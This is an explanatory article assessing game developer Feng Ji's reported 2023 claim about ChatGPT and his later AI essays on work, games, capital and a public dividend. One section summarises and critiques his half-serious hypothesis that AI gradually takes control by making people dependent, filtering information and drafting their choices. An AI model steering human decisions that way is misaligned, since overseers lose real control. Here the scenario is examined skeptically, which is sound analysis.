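# Feng Ji's February 2023 Weibo essay on ChatGPT: what it claimed and how the claims held up

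## Feng Ji and what he wrote about ChatGPT in February 2023

Feng Ji (冯骥) is a Chinese video game developer. He is co-founder and chief executive of the studio Game Science, and produced its action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. He entered the industry in 2004 and worked for a time at Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company. According to Global Voices' *Does Black Myth Wukong conquer the game world with its free spirit* (2024), he had been a game addict throughout his school years and soon turned against the way the industry made money. Three years into the job, while the government was acting against online game addiction, he wrote a long blog post called "Who kills our games?". In it he discussed the industry's competition for players' attention and asked why designers drift further and further from players.

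In February 2023, people who did not follow games had little reason to know Feng Ji's name. The game that made him famous, *Black Myth: Wukong*, came out eighteen months later, on 20 August 2024. Bloomberg's *Over a million people flock to play Black Myth* (2024) reported that within hours it was the fourth most popular title ever on Steam, the main online store for PC games.

According to a secondhand description, Feng posted an essay on the Chinese social media platform Weibo in February 2023 that called ChatGPT possibly the most important event of his lifetime, and the essay was widely shared. The original post has not been found, nor has its text in a repost, a press report from that month or a later quotation. The essay's exact date and length are therefore unknown, as are the reasons he gave, what he expected for work and the economy, and anything he asked of his readers.

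Feng's later statements can't replace the essay as evidence of what he thought in February 2023. At the 2024 Beijing Culture Forum, he said that generative AI makes design work cheap and levels out skill, but that its output is rather bland in personality and feeling (Zhang Ni 张妮, *《黑神话:悟空》制作人冯骥:游戏+非遗打动海外玩家*). He may already have thought this in 2023, or he may have come to think it while finishing his game. The WeChat commentator Jie Xin (介心, 2026) wrote in *冯骥的8000字长文* that the question of what people will do once AI does most of the work had troubled Feng for several years. This is consistent with an early interest but doesn't show when it began.

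That leaves one reported sentence, and the month in which he would have written it.

### What ChatGPT was

On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave written answers to questions and instructions typed in ordinary language. It ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾, 2023), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave one of the plainer Chinese accounts of how ChatGPT worked, dividing the process into pre-training and human adjustment.

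In pre-training, the model is trained on a great deal of text from the internet, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns which tokens tend to follow which. In Xu's example, after enough text, a model will predict the Chinese conjunction 而且 ("but also") after 不但 ("not only"), although nobody has taught it grammar. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

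A model with only this training continues a text, which is different from answering a question. The human adjustment narrows that gap in three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning, people supply examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them.
- In reward modelling, people compare several answers to the same question, and a second model learns to score answers as they would.
- In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

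Xu traced ChatGPT's best-known fault to the same design. People distinguish fairly sharply between what they know and what they don't. A model built on the statistics of tokens can only approximate that distinction, so it sometimes states an invention in the same tone as a fact. Early users soon ran into this. *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, a 2023 journal news article, described several enthusiastic paragraphs from ChatGPT on how to use churros, the fried pastries, in surgery. When someone asked for a poem whose lines began with the letters of "Written by ChatGPT", the initials came out as "WRITBNAGPTHAPT".

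Mostly, though, ChatGPT's range impressed newcomers. The best-known AI success in China until then was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. On 9 February, the local newspaper Nanhai Today (2023) wrote that AlphaGo had won only at Go, while ChatGPT had entered daily work and life. Its examples were writing and debugging programs, composing song lyrics and fairy tales, and explaining Warren Buffett's investment strategy. One system did all this, and users could correct it mid-conversation. A writer for the news site Huanqiu (环球网) found that ChatGPT's answers on serious subjects were logical and well worded but never went beyond the commonplace, yet was still amazed by how clear and fast they were.

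### China in February 2023

OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, but people there found ways to use it. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a newsletter post with translated examples, described many registration tutorials on the video site Bilibili and many small apps inside WeChat that passed questions to ChatGPT for people without an account. One user tried to get it to write a third film in the patriotic *Wolf Warrior* series. In *chatgpt 会改变世界吗?*, the programmer Walter Fan (2023) described the usual obstacle, which was needing a foreign phone number to receive the sign-up message. Fan rented a virtual British number for a dollar through Alipay, then asked ChatGPT for Python code to draw a line chart. Anyone in China with a little patience could therefore try ChatGPT, and a games developer like Feng would have had no trouble doing so.

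In slides for a lecture at Sichuan University's library, Hu Lin (胡琳, 2023) showed that search interest in ChatGPT had climbed from its release to a peak on 7 February, as of 8 March. That day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model built in, and Baidu, China's leading search company, announced its own chatbot. Alibaba confirmed the next day that it was testing one. By 27 February there were reports of a project team at Tencent, Feng's former employer and a backer of *Black Myth*. Google lost nearly 120 billion dollars in market value, by Hu's figures, after its hurried presentation of a rival chatbot, Bard, contained an error.

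Chinese commentators had mixed feelings about all this, since the breakthrough was American. ChinaTalk's *China's ChatGPT Fever* translated one who complained that Chinese internet writing had become too poor, and too confined to separate platforms, to train a good model. The commentator also repeated a joke that an earlier Baidu chatbot had learned to talk from Weibo comments. The government took a more measured line. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* translated a 24 February press conference at which Chen Jiachang, a senior science ministry official, stressed AI's strategic importance and described ChatGPT as a phenomenon.

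By mid-February, people in Feng's industry were making specific forecasts. Lv and Liu (2023), in *Using ChatGPT Will Separate Winners From Losers, Chinese Game Firms Say*, quoted Guo Weiwei, head of the game company Xishanju, who expected AI-generated content to change many aspects of game-making within five years. He also expected animation artists to become trainers of models. Executives could see why this mattered, since a large game needs enormous quantities of dialogue and artwork, and ChatGPT produced text for almost nothing.

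### How much the reported sentence claims

Calling ChatGPT possibly the most important event of one's lifetime was bold but not eccentric. Zhao Hejuan (2023), writing on the technology site TMTPost on 10 February, called it "a real game changer" after years of unimpressive progress in AI. Huanqiu noted that Bill Gates had repeatedly ranked AI alongside the computer and the internet.

"Possibly" makes the claim much safer, because a person can call ChatGPT a serious candidate and still think it quite likely that something else will matter more. "Lifetime" strengthens it, because the working life of someone who joined the games industry in 2004 includes the smartphone and the spread of the internet through China. Without the Chinese original, it is hard to say how much Feng meant by either word.

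The sentence sounds like a description, but it is also a forecast. In February 2023 people could see that ChatGPT wrote fluently on almost any subject and had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Its fluency made it reasonable to infer that the same method would be useful in many kinds of work. The number of users was weaker evidence, since many people may try a free novelty without it changing how they live. Calling ChatGPT the most important event of a lifetime also meant assuming that its errors would become rarer and its cost would fall, and neither was certain. Huanqiu pointed out that data, computing power and algorithms were all very expensive, while customers expected the cost of each extra piece of content to fall to almost nothing. It is unknown whether Feng dealt with these points.

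The sharpest Chinese objection came a little later, again from Xu. In *"常人""自欺"与聊天软件* (2023), Xu argued that ChatGPT merely combined old chatbot technology with deep learning (the training of large neural networks), involved no real scientific innovation, and owed its partial success to huge quantities of human text. Xu also tested it on invented dialogue and found that it reproduced stock exchanges but could not portray the inner conflicts of literary characters.

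The first half of this objection does little to weaken the sentence credited to Feng. An old technique can still change a great deal once it works well enough for a hundred million people to use it, and an "event" depends more on what happened in the world than on scientific novelty. The dialogue test is a bigger problem for a maker of story-driven games, because it suggests that the model was weakest at the part of the work Feng would most want done well. But it tested only one early version. Xu's article appeared after February, so the essay cannot have answered it.

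### Whether the essay was widely shared

No response to the February 2023 essay is on record that resembles the response to a post Feng certainly wrote in January 2025. In that post he described the work of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an achievement on the level of national destiny. Afra, in *DeepSeek and Destiny*, traced the whole "national destiny" discussion of that winter to him. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, added to the discussion, headlines used the phrase, and a forged reply in the name of DeepSeek's founder circulated on the Chinese internet.

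This does not prove that few people read the essay. Authors delete or hide old posts, and in a month when many people in China were writing about ChatGPT online, journalists had no special reason to quote a developer whose game was unfinished. If the essay spread, it was probably among players and developers already waiting for *Black Myth*.

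## How the essay's claims compare with what happened

No source records a prediction about jobs, games or the economy in the essay, so only its general claim that something very important had begun can be tested. If that claim was right, the technology should have kept improving after February 2023, and by now it should be changing how people work, what they make and how much economies produce.

In 2023, other people in the games business did make forecasts with dates. Those forecasts show what an informed person in Feng's position could have expected, though he may have expected something else.

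### Capability

In early 2023, ChatGPT was good at producing single answers. A lecturer writing in HKU Business School's *ChatGPT的威力和软肋* (2023) reported that it could help people pass business school, law school and medical licensing exams. The lecturer also gave it an essay question set for students and judged the answer worth a B or better.

For the capability claim to hold up, models had to get much better at long tasks, because most paid work is longer than an exam answer and errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 36% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% raises the completion rate to about 82%. This is a simplification, since real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, but it explains why a modest gain in reliability can turn a chatbot into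 something that works alone for hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this directly by timing skilled people on software tasks and estimating how long a task can take them before a model's success rate falls to half. Its estimate was about five minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after Feng's essay, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The later estimate has a very wide margin of error, but even at its low end, the task length had grown about twentyfold in under three years.

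METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Work inside a company often has neither feature, so METR's result doesn't mean that a model could do half of all five-hour jobs.

Progress continued in 2026. Wei Yingzi (韦英姿, 2026) reports in *冯骥约八千字长文谈AI冲击* that in November Feng had been playing a batch of browser games made with a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and found many of them strikingly complete. Making even a small game is harder for a model than answering an exam question, because many pieces of code have to work together. But this is one experienced player's impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how much people helped the model.

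The claim credited to Feng depended on models improving greatly and continuing to improve. They have, so the claim held up on capability. The gains did not run out early, although anyone who agreed with Xu that ChatGPT owed its success to sheer quantities of text might have expected them to.

### Work

In February 2023, Long Zhiyong of Alibaba's cloud gaming department told Lv and Liu that it might take a few years before all industries used ChatGPT in a truly productive way. This was a cautious forecast about use, which can spread among workers without changing how many of them have jobs or what they earn. An effect on work would show up as a change in employment, hours or pay for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with similar workers elsewhere.

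In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for such a change in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot use was widespread, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

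In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a more worrying pattern in payroll records covering millions of workers up to July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

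Part of the American decline may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring juniors at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within one firm removes the effect of problems specific to that firm, but it can't fully remove the effect of a slump that affects junior programmers at all firms. The Danish result is an average over workers of all ages, so it could hide a loss among beginners. At the end of 2025, the most reasonable reading was that AI had had little effect on most workers and had possibly made it harder for young people to enter a few occupations.

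Both studies end before the more capable models of 2026. A model's success rate on long tasks also doesn't measure the share of a job that has gone. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) argued in *谁拥有财富？* that completing a task is different from carrying the whole responsibility for a job. A model may help a doctor analyse a scan, but a hospital can't make it responsible for the treatment. But Guancha also said that a company that once needed a hundred people for some work may need twenty, and that the technology doesn't determine what happens to the other eighty or whether the twenty are paid more. Cheaper services may create new demand, since a small business that could never afford a designer or a lawyer can now buy some of what they do, though AI may meet that demand too.

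This argument has no employment data behind it and doesn't establish which effect will be larger. The firmer evidence on Chinese workers comes from individual companies, and it can show what happened to a task but not to the labour market as a whole. As of December 2026, it is too early to judge what the essay claimed about work.

### Making games

Games, Feng's own trade, are digital from beginning to end, and studios began using generative AI almost at once. In *Fragging the talent*, Peng and Xiao described an employee of a Chinese game company whose job was to send artwork back to outside studios for changes. Even a tiny edit cost 1,000 yuan for a day's work, and the artists grew impatient after three rounds. He began making the drafts himself with an image generator. Liang Qiwei, founder of the studio S-Game, asked ChatGPT to write detailed descriptions of four characters, fed them into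 the image generator Midjourney, and posted the four sketches on Weibo.

Peng and Xiao also wrote that generative AI can raise productivity by at least 50%, but did not explain how anyone had measured this. A better documented case is the Hong Kong-listed company Gala Sports. Mochizuki and Zhang (2023) report in *Video game studios are so scared of A.I* that Gala used to outsource the making of realistic 3D heads, which took two weeks and cost up to 200,000 yuan. With tools Gala had built on public image generators, the task took half a day's labour.

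That is an enormous saving on one task, but a large game contains thousands of different tasks. If making heads accounts for 2% of a project's cost, making them for free saves 2%. Developers still have to design, program and test everything else and fit it together. Prices in Japan pointed to a similar limit. Mochizuki and Zhang reported that a character illustration usually cost upward of 100,000 yen to outsource, while the AI service Crypko charged 4,980 yen a month and 980 yen for a commercial licence on each image. But an artist still had to finish Crypko's pictures. AI Works, which sold machine-drawn illustrations with the human finishing included, still charged half the usual price.

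Several people gave Mochizuki and Zhang forecasts that are still running:

- The head of a major Japanese studio was preparing for half of its programmers and designers to be unnecessary within five years, which means by 2028.
- Kenji Fukuyama, an analyst at UBS Securities, thought AI could halve the money and time that a blockbuster needs, at a time when some cost more than 200 million dollars.
- Jiro Ishii, a game creator, expected that in a decade or two everyone would be able to make their own games.

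Ishii may have been too cautious. Wei reported that a few of the browser games Feng tried in November 2026 made him lose track of time. Browser games are far smaller than *Black Myth*, but Ishii's forecast was about ordinary people making games, and after three years it looks well on its way to coming true. To confirm Fukuyama's forecast, a studio would have to finish a blockbuster-size game for half the usual money. Savings on heads and illustrations aren't enough to confirm it.

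Professional studios have adopted generative AI more slowly than the forecasts suggested. The organisers of the Game Developers Conference, the industry's main professional gathering, surveyed about 2,300 people for their *2026 State of the Game Industry* report, published in January, which gives a fair picture of the end of 2025. Some 36% used generative AI in their work. Of those, 81% used it for research and brainstorming, and only 19%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, used it to generate game assets such as models, pictures and sounds. The share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry had risen from 18% in 2024 to 52%.

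In the same survey, 28% of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years. Studios had expanded too fast during the pandemic and then cancelled projects when borrowing became more expensive, so it would be wrong to attribute these losses to AI. Only 7% of respondents generate assets with AI, which makes it hard to see how AI could have replaced more than a quarter of the workforce. Most respondents were Western developers, so the results may not apply to Chinese studios, where managers such as Gala's pushed staff to adopt AI tools.

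Studios still differed in their use of AI in 2026. GamingBolt reported in August that Sony's PlayStation teams were using it to generate placeholder voices and art early in production. CD Projekt Red and Pocketpair, the makers of *The Witcher* and *Palworld*, had spoken of avoiding the technology. Players' hostility is one reason for caution. GamesRadar+ reported the same day that *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* and a new *Tomb Raider* were among the games that had met considerable pushback over confirmed or suspected AI assets.

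Feng's own studio, Game Science, is keeping AI-generated content out of the design and asset stages of its next game, *Black Myth: Zhong Kui*, for now. On 10 August 2026, a fan on Weibo asked how much current AI could speed up the game's development, and Yang Qi, a co-founder of the studio and art director of the series, replied that those stages would stay away from it. 3DM's *杨奇谈《黑神话：钟馗》开发进度 暂不用AI坚持手搓！* (2026) printed the reply in Chinese. Yang said this was not out of resistance, pointed to the film director Christopher Nolan's success with older techniques, and added that there would be plenty of time for AI.

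Yang's phrase 站好最后一班岗 means to stand one's last watch properly, as a soldier or an employee does before leaving a post, and he ended it with a question mark. He seems to half expect that making games by hand is coming to an end, and to want to do it well while it lasts. The English version that GamesRadar+ quoted, "to stand our ground until the very end", sounds more defiant. The reply was also narrower than some of the headlines. As 3DM pointed out, it covers the design and asset stages of one game. Yang said nothing about programming, testing or translation.

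So Game Science's choice is poor evidence that AI can't do the work. Yang didn't give that as a reason, and Feng has made an argument that would justify the choice even if AI did the work well. Huanqiu quoted Feng as saying that once the tools bring everybody to 90 points, a studio has to spend longer finding a way to 95. On this view, better AI makes slow handwork more valuable at the top of the market, as long as players can tell the difference.

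The essay's general claim about creative production held up in part. AI has changed how people make drafts, prototypes and small games, but it has changed how they make large games much less. In February 2023, Guo Weiwei of Xishanju expected great change within five years, a period that doesn't end until early 2028.

### The economy

If Feng meant that a great many people would soon use such systems, his prediction had come true by the end of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's official internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025. That was 36.5% of the population and more than double the number six months earlier.

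An economic effect would have to appear as faster growth in productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, beyond what other causes explain. Even a tool that everybody uses may raise productivity little at first. The Danish users saved about 3% of their time, even though they were in occupations chosen because chatbots suited them. The saving would be smaller across a whole economy, and workers would spend some of it on longer breaks or on checking the chatbot's answers.

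In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated the productivity gain from AI as roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving at 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66% over a decade, which would be far too small for the most important event of anybody's lifetime.

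Acemoglu's formula holds up better than the numbers he put into it. He took the savings from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers a little faster. A model that finishes a four-hour task alone saves much more than 14%, and makes many more tasks worth handing over. If AI took on 20% of tasks and cut their cost by half, the same multiplication would give 10%. Those inputs are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on AI's capability and on how quickly businesses reorganise around it. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than making existing tasks cheaper.

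Even a clear rise in productivity would not show who benefits from it. Guancha cited Engels' pause, economic historians' name for the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, when output per worker grew quickly and real wages did not keep up. If something similar happens with AI, national statistics may look excellent while most people notice little improvement. At the end of 2025, AI's economic effect was small wherever researchers had measured it carefully. As of December 2026, it is too early to say how large the effect will become, and the early estimates are based on systems that are now badly out of date.

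### Why the evidence can't settle the matter

Even if the effects on work and output had been large and undisputed, Feng's claim would still be hard to confirm, because it ranks ChatGPT against everything else in a lifetime, and that ranking depends on what a person considers important.

In 2023, well-informed people judged ChatGPT's importance by very different standards. Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, reported that Henry Kissinger considered ChatGPT the most important technological invention since printing, while Bill Gates called it the second time in his life that technology had truly shaken him. Kissinger was comparing inventions over five centuries, and Gates was describing his own reaction. The economist Wen Yi, a professor at Antai College of Economics and Management, called ChatGPT a milestone in the Third Industrial Revolution, which computers brought about,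 and denied that it marked the start of a Fourth (Antai College of Economics and Management, *Wen Yi*, 2023). Wen could accept every measurement of AI's progress since then and still maintain that AI is a continuation of the computer revolution.

ChatGPT's importance also depends on what the name refers to. OpenAI's competitors were building their own language models in 2022, and one of them would probably have released something similar before long if ChatGPT had never appeared. Someone judging the product alone may therefore conclude that it brought the AI boom forward by a year or so, but anyone who uses the name to mean the moment when the public met this technology will give it much more credit. Feng's reported sentence fits either reading, and there is no way to choose between them without his reasons.

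The claim that ChatGPT was possibly the most important event of Feng's lifetime is considerably more plausible in December 2026 than when he is said to have made it, because models kept improving and people stayed interested after the novelty wore off. Li Mingrui of the game company HyperGryph reminded Lv and Liu in February 2023 that a year earlier game developers had been "all about the metaverse", the shared virtual worlds then supposed to be the future of the internet. A developer who had made the same claim about the metaverse would look foolish now. But Feng was still in mid-career in 2023, and most of the effects that would show whether ChatGPT ranks that high, on wages, output and his own trade, have yet to arrive or be measured.

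## What Feng Ji wrote about AI from 2025 to 2026

Feng's thinking about AI developed across two short posts, from January 2025 and February 2026, and a long essay from November 2026. In the January 2025 post, he celebrated a powerful model that anyone could use for free. By the November 2026 essay, he no longer thought that access to such a model was enough.

### DeepSeek and national destiny

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. Six days later, Feng wrote on Weibo that R1 was an achievement on the level of national destiny because it was powerful, cheap, open-source, free, connected to the internet, and Chinese. He also advised ordinary users on trying it.

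Most of these claims were easy to check. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, on math and programming tests. DeepSeek charged developers about $2 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Anyone could download the model or use it free in DeepSeek's app, which could also search the web. Calling R1 "Chinese" needs a small qualification, since DeepSeek trained its models on chips from the American company Nvidia.

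It's harder to say what would make such a model a matter of national destiny, because Feng's term, *guoyun* (国运), could mean anything from "strategically vital" to something much grander. The word joins the characters for nation and fortune. Afra explains that it comes from an older cosmology that tied the state's fate to the heavens and to the rise and fall of dynasties. Xi Jinping used it without the superstition in 2018, when he told scientists that reform concerned national destiny.

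People took it both ways. Zhou Hongyi put DeepSeek in a Chinese "AI Avengers Team", while feng shui masters travelled to study the family home of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The forged reply in Liang's name was far more modest, saying DeepSeek had added a few screws to the edifice of Chinese AI. Afra's personal impression was that people who had been through the pandemic lockdowns wanted a story in which hardship ends well. A reader living in China, also giving a personal impression, commented that there was little sign of this optimism outside technology circles.

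Feng's reasons are also in tension with each other. An open-source model helps American developers as much as Chinese ones, so openness reduces any national advantage. Afra quotes the writer Kevin Xu, who says that Chinese open-source engineers treat foreign use as proof that their work is good. This explains why openness could be a source of national pride, but that is a much weaker claim than Feng's about national destiny.

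### Seedance and the ten-billion-fold question

On 9 February 2026, Feng wrote about Seedance 2.0, a video-generating model that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had just added to its creative app Jimeng. He announced that the childhood of AIGC (AI-generated content) was over. The technology site IT Home recalled that he had been deeply shaken and a little lost. He asked what the world would be like if AI made content production ten billion times stronger, rather than a hundred.

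He took the number from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a Type I civilisation uses about 10^16 watts and a Type II civilisation about 10^26, roughly the output of a star. Type II therefore uses 10^10, or ten billion, times as much as Type I.

The number is absurd when applied to video. Before generative AI, people were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Ten billion times as much would be 7.2 quadrillion hours a day. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day have about 130 billion waking hours between them, so there would be more than 50,000 hours of new video for every waking hour of every person alive, and nearly all of it would have to go unwatched.

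Feng gave the number as part of a question, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. But the reasoning also holds for much smaller increases, because production can grow almost without limit and attention can't. He based much of his November essay on this.

### The 2026 essay and its half-serious hypothesis

On 27 November 2026, Feng opened a WeChat account with an essay of about 8,000 Chinese characters, *后AI时代最重要的问题* ("The most important question of the post-AI era"). The essay began with a week in which *Grand Theft Auto VI* had broken the entertainment sales record by making about $3.79 billion on its first day. Word had also spread that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. That same week, Feng had been trying the browser games made with Claude Fable 5.2. He wondered what people would do if one day they were no longer needed for any job.

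Feng defined the post-AI era as the time when AI is more intelligent than most people in most fields. His "most important question" was how society should then regard a person's worth.

Before answering, he offered what he called an outrageous claim: AI may have been gradually taking control of the world for four years. It came out of a mealtime conversation with a colleague, and he later wrote a mock-academic paper about it with an AI. The hypothesis goes like this:

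- A clumsy parasite kills its host, while a well-adapted one changes what the host finds rewarding, so that the host feeds it willingly.
- AI rewards people at once for using and building it. Programmers go to bed earlier and managers save money.
- Once a competitor uses AI to double its output and halve its prices, using AI stops being a choice. Pessimists join in too, because the only defence they can see against an evil AI is a stronger good one.
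- AI stays obedient, but it filters the information and drafts the options among which people choose.
- By the time anyone thinks of pulling the plug, power grids, finance and people's livelihoods depend on it.

Feng gave himself as the last example, because he was warning about AI while asking it to summarise for him. He added that AI had also written that joke.

ChatGPT was released four years before November 2026, and none of the three texts comes closer than this to the sentence reported from February 2023. Feng doesn't mention an earlier essay about ChatGPT here, or where he recalls being troubled for several years by the question of people without work. Press accounts of the three texts don't mention one either. The earlier text that IT Home cited alongside the new essay was the Seedance post.

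Much of the hypothesis describes an ordinary race between competitors, which can happen without AI being a parasite or wanting anything. Suppose two studios each earn 10 if neither uses AI. If only one adopts it, that studio earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both adopt it, each earns 7. Each studio earns more by adopting AI whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both earn less than if neither had.

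"Control" requires more than that. Parasites manipulate their hosts because manipulation helped their ancestors to reproduce. AI companies keep the models that customers pay for, which favours models that people find hard to give up, but then it is at least as plausible that the companies are in control. The hypothesis is also nearly impossible to refute, because Feng counts obedience as part of AI's method, and disobedience would count too. His point about AI drafting the options is more serious, and researchers could test it by planting bad recommendations among a model's good ones and measuring how often people approve them.

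### No higher kind of work

Feng's friends reassured him that earlier industrial revolutions had always created new jobs in the end. He admits that he used to cheer himself up with the same argument, until he decided that this time was different in two ways.

Feng's first argument was that machines used to replace muscle, so people could move from fields to factories and then to offices, each time to work that needed more thinking. AI replaces the thinking, he argued, and hundreds of millions of people have no higher kind of work to move to. New industries will appear, but AI may do most of their work too. His second argument was that new technologies once took 20 or 30 years to spread, which gave older workers time to retire. Now, if people invent a job such as managing AI agents, their work becomes training data, and a model one or two versions later can do most of it, while a child's education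 still takes about 20 years.

Guancha objected that workers displaced in the past didn't simply move up to more skilled jobs. Coachmen didn't all become car engineers, yet the car industry grew far larger than the carriage trade. Building, nursing, logistics and farming also have physical constraints that software can't remove by itself. On this view, displaced office workers can move sideways into other jobs. That seems right about jobs but is less reassuring about pay. If millions of former office workers look for work in nursing and building, wages there will fall unless demand grows just as fast.

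Comparative advantage is also a standard economic reason to doubt that work will run out. As long as computing power is limited, it is more profitable to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave some work for people. But that doesn't guarantee them a living. If a model can do an hour of someone's work for 2 dollars, no firm has a reason to pay a person much more than that. Feng pictures a world where no job needs anybody, but it would be enough for his argument if many jobs stopped paying a living wage.

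His point about speed is weaker. A model may acquire a skill within months, but companies have so far taken much longer to reorganise around it.

### Intelligence as capital

Feng worried most that intelligence had, for the first time, left the body and turned from a factor of labour into a factor of capital. Knowledge and judgement used to exist only in people, who sleep, fall ill, resign and can't be copied, so even a mean employer had to hire many educated workers to expand. According to Feng, this supported a social contract in which ordinary people studied hard, gained skills, and received income and respect in return. Now a company can fill a building with chips, connect it to a substation and buy intelligence "wholesale" for the price of electricity, as much as it can pay for.

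Jie Xin put this in economic terms, saying that the elasticity of substitution between human and physical capital had become a large positive number for the first time. This elasticity measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. It was positive long before AI, and Feng's argument depends on whether it exceeds 1. If a firm spends half its budget on staff and half on computing, and the price of computing halves, an elasticity of 2 means the firm switches enough to computing that labour's share of spending falls from 50% to 33%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm still needs people to work alongside the cheaper computing, and labour's share rises to about 59%.

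Feng's claim depends on whether AI mostly replaces educated workers or mostly makes them more useful, and the answer may differ between trades and change as models improve. Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo have a model in which automation moves income from labour to capital, and the WeChat commentator Budongjing (不懂经) used it in July 2026 to argue much as Feng later did. But the model also includes an opposing force, the creation of new tasks for people, which Feng expects to fail.

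If capital does take a larger share, it matters who can own it. Budongjing describes *Hedging the Singularity*, an April 2026 paper by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve. Chen argues that investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their own earnings to AI. In his model, even a 1% yearly chance of a drastic break could make AI shares worth twice as much as others. People who can't buy this insurance may rationally oppose AI even when it benefits society as a whole. Budongjing points out that most small savers can't buy it, since so much of the most valuable AI capital is in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. The paper is also a fair example of buying intelligence wholesale, since Chen had Claude write it in a loop from his instructions.

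### Who earns a living from creative work

Feng thinks that when anyone can make a game, audiences will flourish but most people who make a living from this work won't. He disagrees with optimists, who expect ordinary creators to flourish. He writes that AI has made creative tools equally available, but not distribution, computing power or income.

He starts with attention, arguing that when good works multiply a hundredfold, people tire of trying unknown ones and go back to familiar names. His example is Chinese pop music, where new songs appear by the hundred thousand every day, yet most of the singers who fill stadiums on tour debuted ten or twenty years ago. He expects that if everyone could generate a game as good as *World of Warcraft* with one click, the official version would become more popular, because players' old comrades and shared memories would still be there.

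Feng expected professionals to face millions of hobbyists who happily pay to make things for pleasure, and rivals who copy faster. Imitating a new kind of game used to take competitors long enough that the inventor could earn back the cost. Now they can give a model the promotional video and start on a competing product. Eventually, platforms may generate songs, dramas and games for one viewer at a time. That would leave "public rituals" such as *GTA6* and private entertainment made to order, with no market for anything in between. 凤凰网科技's *冯骥发8000字长文谈AI* (2026) reports that he expected something similar in programming, law and financial analysis.

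His examples are weaker evidence than he suggests. *GTA6* set its record before AI-made games had become serious competition, so the record isn't evidence that AI strengthens the biggest titles. Singers need years to gather enough fans for a stadium, and today's newcomers may fill stadiums in 2040. *Black Myth* was a new title from a studio little known outside China, although it borrowed one of the most famous stories in Chinese literature.

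Guancha thought a middle market could survive. Big-budget games are concentrated in a few companies because they cost so much, and if costs fell tenfold, small studios could live on games for particular tastes and communities. Whether this works depends on how fast costs fall compared with the audience for each game. A game that reaches a tenth as many players but costs a tenth as much to make breaks even as before. But AI doesn't cut the maker's living expenses by nine tenths. As the audience for each game shrinks, those expenses become a larger share of the remaining cost, and hobbyists don't need their games to cover them at all. Guancha's middle market may well exist, but with fewer people earning a full income from it.

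### The dividend

Feng then asked who should own what AI produces. He expected that without intervention, society would go from a K-shaped split, where some people rise while others fall, to an i-shaped one, where a gap nobody can cross separates a few people at the top, like the dot, from everyone below.

He argued that everyone, even people who have never written code or bought a technology stock, holds "original shares" in AI, the kind that founders receive. Models learned from thousands of years of culture and from what billions of ordinary people put online. Even models that train on data made by other models rely on inherited mathematics, logic and programming languages. In his view, scientists and entrepreneurs who take risks deserve generous rewards, but not the right to fence off a common inheritance for ever. On 30 November the Shaanxi news site Cnwest (西部网) took up the same idea,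 describing AI as living off savings that humanity had built up over thousands of years.

Feng's proposal keeps payment according to work as the main principle, as China's constitution does. If AI replaces human labour and creates excess wealth, society would take a public dividend from that wealth and divide it equally per head. Feng distinguishes this from a universal basic income that technology companies grant out of pity, because people would receive the dividend by right, as heirs.

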